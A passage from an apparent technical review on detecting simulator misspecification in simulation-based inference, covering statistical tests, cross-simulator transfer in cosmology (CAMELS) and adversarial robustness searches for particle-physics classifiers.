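In each local test, a high tᵢ is evidence for the distortion. Adding up the tᵢ gives an aggregated test, which can detect many small distortions even when none stands out. To calibrate each test, the researchers run the original simulator many times and record how often it produces a value at least as high as the observed one.

When many tests are run, some will give low p-values by chance. Anau Montel and colleagues tried the method on a wavy signal measured at 100 points, with distortions of three widths centred at each point, giving 300 local tests and 3 aggregated ones. If all 303 were independent, about 95% of undistorted signals would have at least one p-value below 0.01. The tests are not independent because they overlap, so the researchers use simulations to correct for the number of tests. For each simulated signal, they compute all 303 p-values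 and keep the smallest. The global p-value is the share of simulated signals whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the smallest from the observed signal.

When they added a single bump 21 points wide, the lowest local p-value had the right location and width. When they added many small bumps of that width, the aggregated test identified the width. They also tested one detector's real recording of GW150914, the first gravitational wave observed. They looked for distortions of 1 and 11 time steps across 102 steps and found global p-values of a few tenths, which gave no sign of misspecification. Distortions of other shapes could still be present, because the method is designed to find only the kinds that someone has chosen to simulate.

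*Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (Kelly, Nott and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that identifies which summaries the simulator cannot match. The method gives each summary an adjustable shift, measured in standard deviations, with a prior that favours zero, and infers the shifts together with the simulator's parameters. If the posterior for a shift moves away from its prior, the simulator cannot match that summary without the shift.

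### How the tests can mislead

A summary may discard the feature that differs between simulated and real data. Huang and colleagues give the example of a simulator that produces only symmetric, bell-shaped data, while the real data are skewed. The mean and variance of the two can match perfectly, but replacing the variance with the skewness exposes the difference. A summary network trained to infer the simulator's parameters may discard a feature that never varies in the simulator, even if it varies in the real data, because keeping it doesn't help infer those parameters.

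Bayer and Spergel show how much a poor summary can weaken a test. They compared control cells with cells whose DNA a protein had cut, using measurements that included the number of damaged spots in each cell. Taking the median for each group of cells that received the same treatment hid most of the effect, because the median number of spots was nearly always zero. A test on the medians needed 54 such groups on each side to detect the difference half the time, while PQMass, applied to the individual cells, needed about 11. PQMass also showed that the excess was among cells with more spots. This led the researchers to a simpler test, which compared the share of cells with any spots and needed about seven groups. They chose that test after seeing the data, so it would need confirmation in a new experiment.

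A test on a single observation has little power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a difference that exists. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a simulator of Germany's early COVID-19 outbreak. They then removed one part of the simulator at a time and tested whether they could tell the resulting case counts from the original simulator's.

| Part removed | Detected from 1 series | Detected from 2 series | Detected from 5 series |
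|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
| How cases are observed and reported | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| The carrier stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

For Germany, the researchers had only one real outbreak to test. Its MMD was well below the rejection threshold, and they concluded that the simulator was well specified for that period. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because with a single series the test would miss a fault as serious as leaving out the carrier stage 37% of the time.

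A tester who has repeated observations should keep them separate instead of averaging them. Bayer and Spergel simulated 100 measurements of the early universe's radiation, then compared PQMass on the separate measurements with a standard test on their average. When contamination varied between measurements, PQMass could detect it at amplitudes as small as one eighth of those the standard test needed.

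Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because no simulator is exact and a large enough sample will reveal any difference. Suppose the artifact in the two-cue example agrees with the label in 93.3% of target cases, instead of 50%. The two cues then agree with each other in 76% of target cases, compared with 77% in the simulator. With 200 simulated and 200 target cases, the PQMass statistic would be about what chance would produce. With 100,000 of each, the one-point difference adds 27.8 to the statistic, nearly as much as the 27-point gap did with 200. Yet the classifier's accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.3%. The tester should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the p-value, and decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. Schmitt and colleagues include such a threshold in their definition of misspecification, but setting it requires knowing how much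 a given difference would degrade the model's answers.

The size of the MMD is a poor guide to the size of the error. In another experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer features of handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4, and told it which digit each image showed. On familiar images, the MMD was 0.026 and the average error was 0.124. On the digit 9, which the network had never seen, the MMD was 2.470 and the error was 0.693. On familiar digits in extreme styles, the MMD was much lower than for the 9, at 0.165, but the error was higher, at 0.896.

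These tests miss some serious faults. *MIRA* (2026) points out that PQMass compares the overall distributions of two samples and cannot check whether the relationship between an input and its answer is right. The simulator with a constant offset, described earlier, can pass every comparison with real data even though estimates based on it are wrong.

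## Testing a trained model on a second simulator

Measuring how much a simulator's faults worsen a model's answers requires test cases with known answers. Real data often lack these, but a second simulator can supply them. For example, a network trained on the simulator with a constant offset of 2 would give estimates 2 too low when tested on a second simulator without the offset.

A cross-simulator test applies a model trained on one simulator, with its weights frozen, to the output of another. The test can show whether the model's accuracy depends on something the two simulators do differently. Because the second simulator also differs from the real system, the test doesn't measure how well the model would do in real use.

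### Running the test

1. Choose a second simulator that treats the suspected process differently, and changes as little else as possible. Modi, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, built six simulators from interchangeable parts, so that a pair could differ in one part alone. If two simulators differ in everything, a failure does not show which difference caused it.
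2. Match the selection and preprocessing. The rule for which cases to include must mean the same thing in both simulators. If the preprocessing rescales each input by an average, that average must come from the first simulator's training data, because recomputing it on the second would hide part of the difference.
3. Freeze the weights. Retraining or recalibrating on the second simulator would hide the failures that the test is meant to find.
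4. Score the model on held-out cases from both simulators.

The scores should cover error, bias and calibration. For N cases with true values θᵢ, estimates μᵢ and stated standard deviations σᵢ, these are:

RMSE = √[Σ(μᵢ − θᵢ)² / N]

bias = Σ(μᵢ − θᵢ) / N

χ² = Σ[(μᵢ − θᵢ) / σᵢ]² / N

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of an error, and the bias is positive if the estimates are too high on average. The mean chi-squared should be about 1 if the model's stated uncertainties are right. A value of 9 means the errors are typically three times as large as the stated uncertainties.

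The tester also needs a baseline. Suppose the second simulator lacks the artifact from the two-cue example, so both cues behave there as they do in the target.

| | Tested on first simulator | Tested on second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on first simulator | 95% | 50% |
| Trained on second simulator | 80% | 80% |

The second column gives the better comparison, because both classifiers are tested on the same cases. Their accuracy there differs by −30 points, a difference that Thakkar and Shah (2026) call the paired transfer gap in *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*. Accuracy also falls by 45 points along the first row, but that could happen because the second simulator's cases are harder. If the genuine cue agreed with the label only 60% of the time there, even a classifier that used nothing else would fall from 80%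 to 60%.

The gap can also be misleading. In the first column, the classifier trained on the second simulator scores 15 points lower, even though it relies on no artifact. The other classifier scores higher because it uses the artifact in the test cases. The tester should therefore report both comparisons.

The precision of the scores depends on the number of independent cases. Thakkar and Shah tested on 174,487 galaxies from 300 simulated boxes of space. Galaxies in the same box share large-scale structure, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole boxes.

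### A network that failed on CAMELS-CROCODILE

The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations of small boxes of the universe for training and testing neural networks. They are grouped into suites, including IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID. Each suite has its own code and its own model of processes too small for the code to resolve, such as supernovae and the growth of black holes. Both release energy that heats or expels the surrounding gas, which cosmologists call feedback. Within a suite, the researchers vary the strength of the feedback and the properties of the universe itself. These properties include Ωₘ, the density of matter, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and σ₈, which measures how strongly matter clumps and ranges from 0.6 to 1.0.

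In *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS*, Genel, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network to infer both parameters from galaxies' positions and their velocities along the line of sight. This type of network processes points and the links between neighbouring points. The training simulations varied 35 parameters around the standard IllustrisTNG model. One of these, the distance below which the code weakens gravity between particles, was purely numerical.

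*The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* tests this network, with its weights frozen, on 201 simulations from a different code with a different model of feedback. The box size, mass resolution and file format matched those of the training data, but the rule for selecting galaxies needed care. These codes represent stars by "star particles", each standing for millions of solar masses, and Genel and colleagues kept galaxies with at least 20 of them. In CAMELS-CROCODILE, a gas particle can turn into one to four star particles, depending on a setting that varies between simulations. With the setting at four, 20 star particles have a quarter of the mass they have with the setting at one. Selecting by particle count would therefore have made the sample depend on a numerical setting, admitting smaller galaxies in some simulations than in others.

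The researchers selected by stellar mass instead. They set the threshold at 194 million solar masses (in the simulations' units), which is 20 times the mass of a typical star particle in IllustrisTNG, and scaled it with the density of ordinary matter. Using a threshold of 150 million on the first 128 simulations changed the errors by at most 5%.

| Test simulations | Ωₘ error (RMSE) | Ωₘ mean χ² | σ₈ error (RMSE) | σ₈ mean χ² |
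|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out IllustrisTNG | 0.035 | — | 0.093 | — |
| All 201 from CAMELS-CROCODILE | 0.132 | 30 | 0.124 | 25 |
| The 155 with no more galaxies than seen in training | 0.053 | 4.6 | 0.107 | 22 |

Both parameters span a range of 0.4, so always answering the middle of the range would give an error of about 0.115. On the new simulations, the network's errors for both parameters were slightly larger than that. The error for σ₈ rose by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 3.8 for Ωₘ, because it was already 0.093 on IllustrisTNG, close to 0.115. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that σ₈ transferred better.

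The stated uncertainties did not grow to match the errors. A mean chi-squared of 30 means errors were typically about 5.5 times the stated standard deviation. This mean chi-squared leaves out the three worst simulations for each parameter, and including them raises it to 56 for Ωₘ and 265 for σ₈. Someone applying the network to real galaxies would see narrow posteriors and have no sign from the network that those posteriors were wrong.

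A less varied test would have missed this. On 27 simulations that used the new code's standard settings and differed only in their random starting conditions, the network overestimated Ωₘ by only 0.013 and σ₈ by only 0.028 on average. The mean chi-squared was 1.1 for Ωₘ and 1.4 for σ₈. The second simulator's parameters therefore need to vary as widely as the first's.

### Whether the model failed because it was extrapolating

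A model can fail on a second simulator because the inputs are unlike any in its training data, so failure alone does not show that it relies on an artifact. Of the 201 simulations, 46 contained more galaxies than any training simulation, where the maximum was 24,396. These 46 account for nearly nine tenths of the total squared error in Ωₘ, calculated from the errors in the table. Most of them had weak supernova feedback and high values of both cosmological parameters. The errors in Ωₘ were correlated with the strength of the supernova feedback, but this correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of galaxies.

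In several simulations with true Ωₘ values between about 0.35 and 0.5, the network predicted values between 0.07 and 0.12, and in one case below zero. These underestimates are surprising because more matter makes more galaxies, so an input with too many galaxies might be expected to make the network overestimate Ωₘ.

A controlled sweep helps explain this. The researchers varied the number of star particles per gas particle from one to four and kept the starting conditions and all other parameters fixed. The number of galaxies above the mass threshold rose from about 5,100 to 9,200. A plausible reason is that lighter star particles release supernova energy in smaller amounts, which do less to stop further stars from forming. The true values stayed at 0.3 for Ωₘ and 0.8 for σ₈. The network's estimate of Ωₘ fell from 0.34 to 0.31, while its estimate of σ₈ rose from 0.74 to 0.89, a shift of about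 2.5 times the network's stated uncertainty. The network therefore associated extra galaxies mainly with stronger clumping and, to a lesser extent, with less matter.

The network receives the logarithm of the number of galaxies as a separate input. The test simulation with the most galaxies had about three times as many as any training simulation. Extrapolating the same response to that number could produce the very low estimates of Ωₘ.

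The sweep nearly demonstrates reliance, because the network's answer changed with a numerical setting that has no counterpart in the real universe. However, the setting alters the galaxies' masses as well as their number, so the sweep does not show that the number alone is responsible. The setting also belongs to the second simulator. A cross-simulator failure can come from an artifact in either the training data or the test data, and the scores alone do not show which dataset is responsible.

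A tester can separate extrapolation from other causes by repeating the comparison on cases within the training range, as in the last row of the table. This removed most of the failure for Ωₘ but barely changed the chi-squared for σ₈, so out-of-range galaxy counts cannot be the main explanation for the σ₈ failure. The researchers suggest that the number of galaxies varies with feedback even when the cosmology is fixed, and that the network wrongly treats these variations as changes in σ₈.

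Other networks have also failed inside their training range. In *Robustness of Neural Ratio and Posterior Estimators to Distributional Shifts*, Filipp, Hezaveh and Perreault-Levasseur (2024) tested networks that estimate the amount of small-scale dark matter from images of galaxies distorted by gravity. They found significant biases when they slightly changed properties such as the shapes of the background galaxies. Some of these changes were within the range of the training data and others were outside it.

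A network trained on more varied simulations may pass where others fail. In *Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies*, de Santi, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained separate networks on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID to infer Ωₘ, and tested each on the other suites. Only the network trained on ASTRID transferred well, with an error of 0.043 on ASTRID and at most 0.047 elsewhere. The researchers think one likely reason is that the number of galaxies in ASTRID's boxes ranges from about 30 to 5,000. The network trained on IllustrisTNG, whose boxes contain 737 galaxies on average, failed on a suite called Magneticum, whose boxes average 3,655. It inferred an Ωₘ of about 0.1 to 0.15 even when the true value was 0.5.

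Varying more parameters within one simulator does not replace testing on a second one. De Santi and colleagues also trained a network on IllustrisTNG simulations that varied 28 parameters, compared with six in the ASTRID set, and it did poorly on the other suites.

### Passing on two simulators and failing on a third

Ni, Genel and colleagues (2023), in *The CAMELS project*, tested a network that infers Ωₘ and σ₈ from maps of the total matter in a slice of the universe. In earlier work, researchers had trained it on IllustrisTNG and found that it did about as well on SIMBA, and the reverse also worked. A tester with only these two suites would have had good reason to trust the network.

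Ni and colleagues tested the IllustrisTNG-trained network on maps from ASTRID. It still inferred Ωₘ correctly but gave biased estimates of σ₈, and it had a similar bias on Magneticum. The maps' appearance did not predict this bias, since ASTRID's maps look more like IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's do. Ni and colleagues speculate that the network uses complex features, possibly numerical ones, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA happen to share, but they did not identify these features.

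A simulator that has supplied training data can't serve as the second simulator in this test, so a model trained on two simulators must be tested on a third. Networks trained on gas temperature maps from either IllustrisTNG or SIMBA did badly on maps from the other. A network trained on both did well on both, but its performance dropped on ASTRID, especially for σ₈. It still did better on ASTRID than the networks trained on one suite, which is why training for agreement between simulators is a possible repair.

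### Transfer that depends on the direction and the task

Transfer between two simulators may work in only one direction. In the ball example, a network trained on throws in still air and in many winds should work in still air, but a network trained only in still air has had no data on how wind affects a throw.

Modi and colleagues found this asymmetry with two models that place galaxies inside clumps of dark matter. One has five parameters, and the other has ten and reduces to the simpler model at certain settings. Networks trained on the ten-parameter model gave consistent results on data from the five-parameter model. When networks were trained on the five-parameter model and tested on data from the ten-parameter model, those that used the bispectrum, which measures patterns among triplets of points, were almost always wrong about both Ωₘ and σ₈. Those that used the power spectrum, which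 is based on pairs, were sometimes right.

Passing on a simpler simulator is therefore weak evidence. A demanding test needs a second simulator that can produce data the first cannot.

Modi and colleagues also swapped the program that identifies clumps of dark matter. Networks using the bispectrum underestimated σ₈ when trained with the simpler program and tested on data from the more sophisticated one, and overestimated it when the programs were reversed. Replacing the full calculation of gravity with an approximation that needs much less computation did no harm in either direction. Both swaps could change some of the networks' input statistics by 10% or more, so the size of a difference did not reliably predict its effect.

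Some tasks transfer much better than others. Thakkar and Shah trained networks to classify each galaxy's surroundings as a void, a sheet, a filament or a knot, and tried all nine combinations of training and test suite from IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID. They scored the networks by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the four classes equal weight. Their best network averaged 0.652. Training it on IllustrisTNG instead of the test suite lowered its score by 0.022 on SIMBA and 0.025 on ASTRID. Training it on SIMBA instead of IllustrisTNG raised its score on IllustrisTNG by 0.011.

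These gaps are small compared with the 0.17 by which the network beat a simpler one that could not pass information between neighbouring galaxies. This comparison is needed because a network that had learned almost nothing would also show a small gap. The researchers suggest that the task transfers well because the correct label depends on matter averaged over a large region, which gravity shapes in much the same way in every suite. The suites differ mainly in which clumps of matter contain galaxies massive enough to include. This fits the dark-matter comparison by Shao and colleagues, in which the positions and speeds of clumps transferred between codes but properties of their centres did not. In both cases, the network did well when its task depended on features that should be similar across simulators.

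### When two simulators count as independent

A successful transfer is evidence against reliance on an artifact only if the second simulator lacks that artifact. Shao and colleagues used ten codes, but every simulation followed 256³ dark-matter particles in a box of the same size. All ten codes could therefore share the artifact described earlier, in which particle masses reveal the matter density. A network that exploited it could work on every code and still fail on real observations.

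Two simulators can therefore be independent with respect to one artifact but not another. For each suspected artifact on the list, the tester should identify the component that produces it and check whether the second simulator contains the same component. The table applies this to the CAMELS suites.

| What to compare | IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID | CAMELS-CROCODILE |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Three codes, two of them descended from GADGET-3 | Built on GADGET-4, the successor to GADGET-3 |
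| Model of unresolved processes | All tie the winds from supernovae to properties of the whole galaxy or its halo of dark matter | Ties the winds to the density and temperature of nearby gas |
| Calibration | Tuned to similar observations of the nearby universe | Supernova feedback tuned to detailed simulations of expanding bubbles of hot gas |
| Resolution | The same number of dark-matter particles per box | The same mass resolution |
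| Processing of the output | The SUBFIND program identifies galaxies | The same program |

ASTRID and IllustrisTNG share some of their physics despite their different names. ASTRID's model of how slowly growing black holes push gas away largely follows IllustrisTNG's equations with different parameter values, and both suites base their treatment of star formation on the same 2003 model. If a model trained on one suite passes a test on the other, that is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on artifacts of these shared parts.

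Shared calibration is harder to notice because it doesn't show in the code. Two teams may write separate programs, and each may then adjust its own until it produces the observed number of galaxies. The programs will then agree on that number even if both produce it for the wrong reasons, and any error in the observations will affect both.

By these criteria, CAMELS-CROCODILE is a reasonably independent test of whether a network trained on IllustrisTNG relies on that suite's model of supernova feedback. It is not an independent test for artifacts of mass resolution or of the program that identifies galaxies. De Santi and colleagues tested for artifacts of that program by including the SWIFT-EAGLE suite, which uses a different one, and the network trained on ASTRID did well on that suite too.

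The same reasoning applies outside physics. Two simulated customers with different instructions are not independent if the same language model plays both, because a sales chatbot that relies on that model's phrasing habits could pass the test with both.

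## Finding which property of the simulator a model depends on

When a model fails on a second simulator, even on cases within its training range, its answers probably depend on something the two simulators do differently. The simulators may differ in dozens of ways, and repairing the model requires knowing which ones matter. The direct way to find out is to change one suspected property of the simulator at a time.

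### What an intervention shows that a correlation does not

Suppose the cases in the two-cue example are images, usually bright when the artifact indicates yes and dark when it indicates no, so that brightness matches the artifact in 90% of cases. The classifier ignores brightness and always gives the answer the artifact indicates. Its answers therefore also match the brightness 90% of the time, and a tester who had not thought of the artifact would probably blame the brightness. But changing only the brightness has no effect on the answers, while changing only the artifact reverses all of them.

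Statistical adjustment can remove a misleading correlation only if someone has measured the property that causes it. An intervention works even for unmeasured properties, provided it doesn't change them. That condition is hard to meet inside a simulator, where one setting often affects several outputs. For instance, the sweep over star particles in CAMELS-CROCODILE changed both the number of galaxies and their masses.

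In the two-cue example, changing only the genuine cue alters the model's confidence but never its answer, so the tester should record both.

An intervention shows that the output depends on a property, but not that the model's answers on the target are wrong.

### Changing one component at a time

Particle physicists have long separated the parts of a simulator. When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, quarks and gluons fly out and radiate more quarks and gluons, a stage called the parton shower. In the next stage, hadronisation, these bind into observable particles, which form a narrow spray called a jet. Nobody can calculate either stage exactly, so programs such as PYTHIA and HERWIG approximate both in different ways.

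Replacing PYTHIA with HERWIG therefore changes both the shower and hadronisation, as *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) points out. To separate the two effects for jets from light quarks and gluons, the researchers compared two HERWIG samples that differed only in the shower, and two samples from a third program, SHERPA, that differed only in hadronisation.

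The cases being compared must also match. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) describes feeding the same initial collisions into PYTHIA and HERWIG and comparing the results after each stage. Because the collisions are the same, a new difference comes from the stage just added. In other simulators, reusing the random seed can make the cases match.

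In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) tested six networks that recognise jets from top quarks. The researchers trained each network on the standard simulation, then tested it on versions with one change each. Some versions altered the simulated detector, for example by making its energy readings slightly too high or by dropping some particle tracks. The researchers based the size of the energy change on a measured disagreement between simulated and real data, so the error was plausible.

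Other versions altered the shower or hadronisation. One set altered the renormalisation and factorisation scales, two numbers that would not affect a complete calculation but do affect one that stops after a few terms. Doubling or halving them changed the networks' measured performance, which therefore depended partly on a choice with no counterpart in nature.

The most accurate networks were generally the most sensitive to the shower and hadronisation models. With its threshold set to keep half of the top-quark jets, the most accurate network, ParticleNet, let through one in 156 of the other jets. The Energy Flow Network let through one in 24 but was much less sensitive, probably because its design gives low-momentum particles little weight. ResNet 50, an image-based network, was an exception because it was both inaccurate and sensitive.

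### Tracing a failure to the simulator's resolution

In *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations*, Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025) found a failure and traced it to a likely cause. They compared seven codes that simulate dark matter under gravity alone, and turned slices of each simulated box into 256 by 256 pixel maps.

They first ran a standard check, starting every code from the same conditions and comparing the power spectra, which measure how unevenly matter is spread at each scale. The spectra agreed to within a few percent at all scales, so by this check the codes were nearly interchangeable.

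The researchers then compared whole maps using PQMass with 50 regions, for which the expected average is 49. They compared about 50 simulations from each code with 500 from Gadget, and repeated the measurement 1,000 times. They also trained a neural network on Gadget maps to infer Ωₘ and σ₈, and tested it on the other codes. They included IllustrisTNG, which adds gas and stars, for comparison.

| Test maps | Mean PQMass statistic | Estimates from the network trained on Gadget |
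|---|---|---|
| Gadget | About 49 | Unbiased |
| Abacus, CUBEP³M and PKDGrav3 | About 64 | Almost unbiased |
| Ramses | About 77 | Errors above 20%, with Ωₘ too high and σ₈ too low |
| IllustrisTNG | About 77 | σ₈ biased; Ωₘ right in many simulations and far off in others |

Replacing Gadget with another gravity code, Ramses, harmed the network's estimates as much as adding gas and stars did. The power spectra gave little indication of this. PQMass flagged Ramses, but it also flagged three codes on which the network's estimates were almost unbiased. Bayer and colleagues explain that the network compresses each map into a few numbers, which can stay the same when the maps differ. For example, CUBEP³M seems to produce the same structures as Gadget in slightly different places, which does not affect the two parameters.

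Rejecting every code that PQMass flagged would therefore have been too cautious. A single run of the test could also have been too lenient, because an average of 64 is below the 5% threshold of 66.

Bayer and colleagues suspected that the network was using small details in nearly empty regions, which the codes simulate differently. Ramses and Enzo, another of the seven codes, use adaptive mesh refinement, which divides space into a grid and splits the cells only where matter is dense. Nearly empty regions keep large cells, so the matter there looks smooth. Gadget calculates forces at the same fine scale everywhere and produces small structures in these regions, but the structures may not be physical.

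They tested this by doubling the resolution of the simulations while keeping the starting conditions and the cosmology the same. The network's estimates were then biased for every code, including Gadget itself, so a change of program alone cannot explain the errors. The network did worse even though higher resolution normally makes a simulation more accurate.

The researchers also changed when Ramses splits a cell. It normally does so when the cell contains the mass of eight particles, and they lowered this threshold to two, which makes Ramses behave more like Gadget. The bias in Ωₘ disappeared. The estimate of σ₈ went from too low to too high, but the error was smaller. The network's answers therefore depend on this threshold, although the threshold does not account for the whole failure.

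Neither experiment shows exactly what the network was using. Doubling the resolution makes the particles lighter, adds small clumps and makes the empty regions less grainy. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the network might infer Ωₘ from the mass of individual particles in sparse parts of the map, the leak that Shao and colleagues had guarded against. A tester could check this by keeping only a random fraction of the particles in a high-resolution simulation and raising their masses to keep the total mass the same. That would restore the graininess but leave the large structures in place.

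### Smoothing as a diagnosis

If the network's errors come from small details, removing those details should remove the errors. Bayer and colleagues blurred the Gadget maps, trained a new network on them, and tested it on maps from other simulations blurred by the same amount. They repeated this with different amounts of blur. With a blur of about six pixels, the estimates became unbiased for both Ramses and the high-resolution version of Gadget. The PQMass statistics also returned to the expected range for every simulation, including IllustrisTNG.

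The amount of blur needed gives a rough size for the features responsible. A pixel is about half a million light-years across, so the structures responsible were smaller than about three million light-years. The same approach could work on other kinds of data, for instance by removing high frequencies from a sound recording.

Blurring also removes real information, which widened the network's error bars and made any remaining bias harder to notice. PQMass may likewise have returned to normal partly because blurred maps contain less detail that could differ.

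Smoothing is also a less direct test than changing a setting in Ramses, because it compares several networks instead of one network's answers before and after a change. The retraining is necessary, however, because the original network had never seen a blurred map and might have failed on one just because the blur was unfamiliar.

### Searching for a dependence that nobody suspected

All these interventions require the tester to suspect a particular property first. To find a dependence that nobody has thought of, a tester can use an algorithm to search for adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input that alter the model's answer.

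Such changes can be very small when a model has many inputs. If a model's output is the sum of 200 inputs, shifting each input up or down at random by 0.01 typically moves the output by 0.01 × √200 ≈ 0.14, while shifting them all up by 0.01 moves it by 200 × 0.01 = 2. In a neural network, the harmful direction may differ between inputs, but the gradient of the loss with respect to each input gives that direction.

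Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, trained a neural network to alter each measurement so as to confuse a classifier without physicists noticing. The classifier was a neural network that distinguished jets produced by Z bosons (the signal) from ordinary jets. The attacking network had to make the signal look ordinary while barely changing the mass and momentum of ordinary jets. The classifier's sensitivity to the signal was about 25% lower than physicists would have expected, though the usual comparison plots showed good agreement. A simpler network that used only four physically motivated features lost about 15%.

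Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, built a search around the checks that physicists use most. These compare simulated and real data on the histogram of each quantity, known as its marginal distribution, and on the correlation between each pair of quantities. The researchers' method, CONSERVAttack, tries to make a network misclassify as many simulated collisions as possible while keeping the histograms and correlations nearly the same. It makes repeated passes through the data:

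1. For each input of each collision, it computes the gradient of the network's loss and keeps only the sign, which shows whether raising or lowering the input would increase the loss.
2. It lists possible changes of different sizes in that direction.
3. It calculates how each change would affect the histograms and correlations of the whole data set, and chooses the change with the lowest cost.
4. It makes no change if every option would exceed a preset limit. It also leaves a collision alone once the network misclassifies it.

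The cost of a change is:

cost = α × D + β × ‖C′ − C‖ / ‖C‖

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the original and altered histograms, which is zero if they are identical. C and C′ are the tables of correlations before and after the change, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The weights α and β set the importance of each part.

A histogram can stay the same even when individual collisions change a lot. If one collision's energy goes from 40 to 60 and another's from 60 to 40, the histogram is unchanged, but the network may now misclassify both.

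When ten networks used 30 quantities to separate Higgs bosons from background, CONSERVAttack changed 89% of their classifications on average. On a jet task with 87 quantities, it changed 67.5%.

The changes may be easier to detect than the researchers suggest. They judged the match partly from plots, since their measures have no agreed threshold. On the jet task, the correlation term in the cost function averaged 0.182, which corresponds to a typical change of at least 0.02 in each correlation. With 10,000 independent collisions, the chance error in a correlation is only about 0.01, and there are 3,741 correlations to compare, so a formal test could probably detect the changes.

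A classifier trained by Bechtle and colleagues could tell altered collisions from original ones. On the Higgs task, removing the collisions it flagged reduced the share that fooled the original network to between 5% and 8%.

### Limiting the search to realistic errors

CONSERVAttack limits the change to the data set as a whole, but does not tie the change in each collision to the accuracy of the detector. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, added this limit. They argue that a perturbation can be mathematically possible and still never arise from a real detector or a realistic modelling error. Their search maximises:

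network's loss − 0.5 × χ² − 0.5 × average of (Δᵢ/σᵢ)²

Here χ² measures how much the histograms change, Δᵢ is the change to input i, and σᵢ is the uncertainty in measuring that input. For example, σᵢ is 2% for a particle's momentum and 0.1% for its direction in two of the three tasks. No input may change by more than 3σᵢ. The changes must also scatter around zero instead of pushing the whole data set in one direction.

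Under these limits, the search changed only 2% to 3% of classifications on three tasks. In one of them, a network separated collisions that produced pairs of top quarks from those that produced pairs of W bosons. At a fixed rate of background rejection, the network kept 58.0% of top-quark collisions, down from 60.0%. A simple rule based on fixed thresholds was unaffected, but it kept only 39.4%.

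| | Bechtle and colleagues | Flek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the change | Histograms and correlations of the whole data set | Histograms, and the measurement uncertainty of each input |
| Classifications changed | 89% on the Higgs task, 67.5% on the jet task | 2–3% on three tasks |
| Whether a trained classifier can recognise the altered cases | Yes, most of them | No, it does no better than chance |

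The stricter limits probably explain much of the lower rate, but the two sets of experiments also used different tasks, inputs and networks. Running both searches on the same network would show how much the limits matter.

Flek and colleagues found that most of the changed cases had been close to the network's decision threshold, where a small shift can change the answer. The smallest of their three networks lost the most accuracy. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies heavily on a few inputs, while the larger networks spread their reliance over many. This explanation is hard to judge because each network performed a different task.

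### Whether these rates measure hidden error

Physicists disagree about how to interpret such rates. Some treat them as an upper limit on the harm that unknown simulator errors could do. Nachman and Shimmin argue that if even the most harmful change has little effect on a network, physicists can safely ignore errors they cannot measure. Bechtle and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They first remove the altered cases that a trained classifier can recognise. If the remaining rate is within the uncertainty physicists already allow for, and the classifier flags real data about as often as simulated data, they leave that uncertainty unchanged. Otherwise they recommend looking for a missing source of error and, if none is found, considering a larger stated uncertainty.

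One objection is that these searches measure sensitivity to changes that never occur in nature. The search uses the network's gradient to push every input in the most harmful direction, and there is no reason to expect a simulator's errors to line up that way. In the example with 200 inputs, random errors move the output by 0.14, while aligned errors move it by 2. Nachman and Shimmin accept that their results would be irrelevant if a complete description of the simulator's uncertainty ruled such changes out, but they say physicists have no such description. Flek and colleagues say that even their stricter test does not show that a bias must exist in nature.

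Some evidence suggests that harmful errors need not be tailored to one network. Bechtle and colleagues tested a network on altered collisions, most of them built using other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. The altered collisions still changed about 70% of the network's classifications on the Higgs task. The directions of harmful errors therefore depend partly on the data and the task.

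In *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, Horowitz and Melchior (2022) trained a network to infer Ωₘ and σ₈ from maps of dark matter. An adversarial pattern changed the power spectrum by less than 0.1% but shifted the estimates by about two standard deviations. They then tried a more realistic error, which depended only on the local density of matter, as an error from a badly calibrated detector might. It had the same average size as the adversarial pattern and shifted the estimates almost as much. They had adjusted its shape by hand to find a harmful one, so the result shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

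Real data provide some evidence for the opposing view. Bechtle and colleagues applied their classifier for altered collisions to real jets recorded in 2012, which were not in its training data. It classified them as unaltered about as often as it did ordinary simulated jets. Real data therefore do not seem to contain many of the changes that CONSERVAttack makes, though they could differ from the simulation in ways the classifier had not learned to detect.

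Neither the 89% nor the 2–3% is strictly an upper limit, because a search may miss a more harmful change. A successful search gives only what Nachman and Shimmin call a "lower bound for the upper bound". The restrictions on a search can also exclude realistic errors. Flek and colleagues rule out changes that push all the data in one direction, which is what a miscalibrated detector does. Physicists check for that error separately, as the ATLAS Collaboration does by shifting energies up or down together, but there may be similar errors that nobody has listed. The rate of 2–3% is therefore the worst effect found among small, balanced measurement errors.

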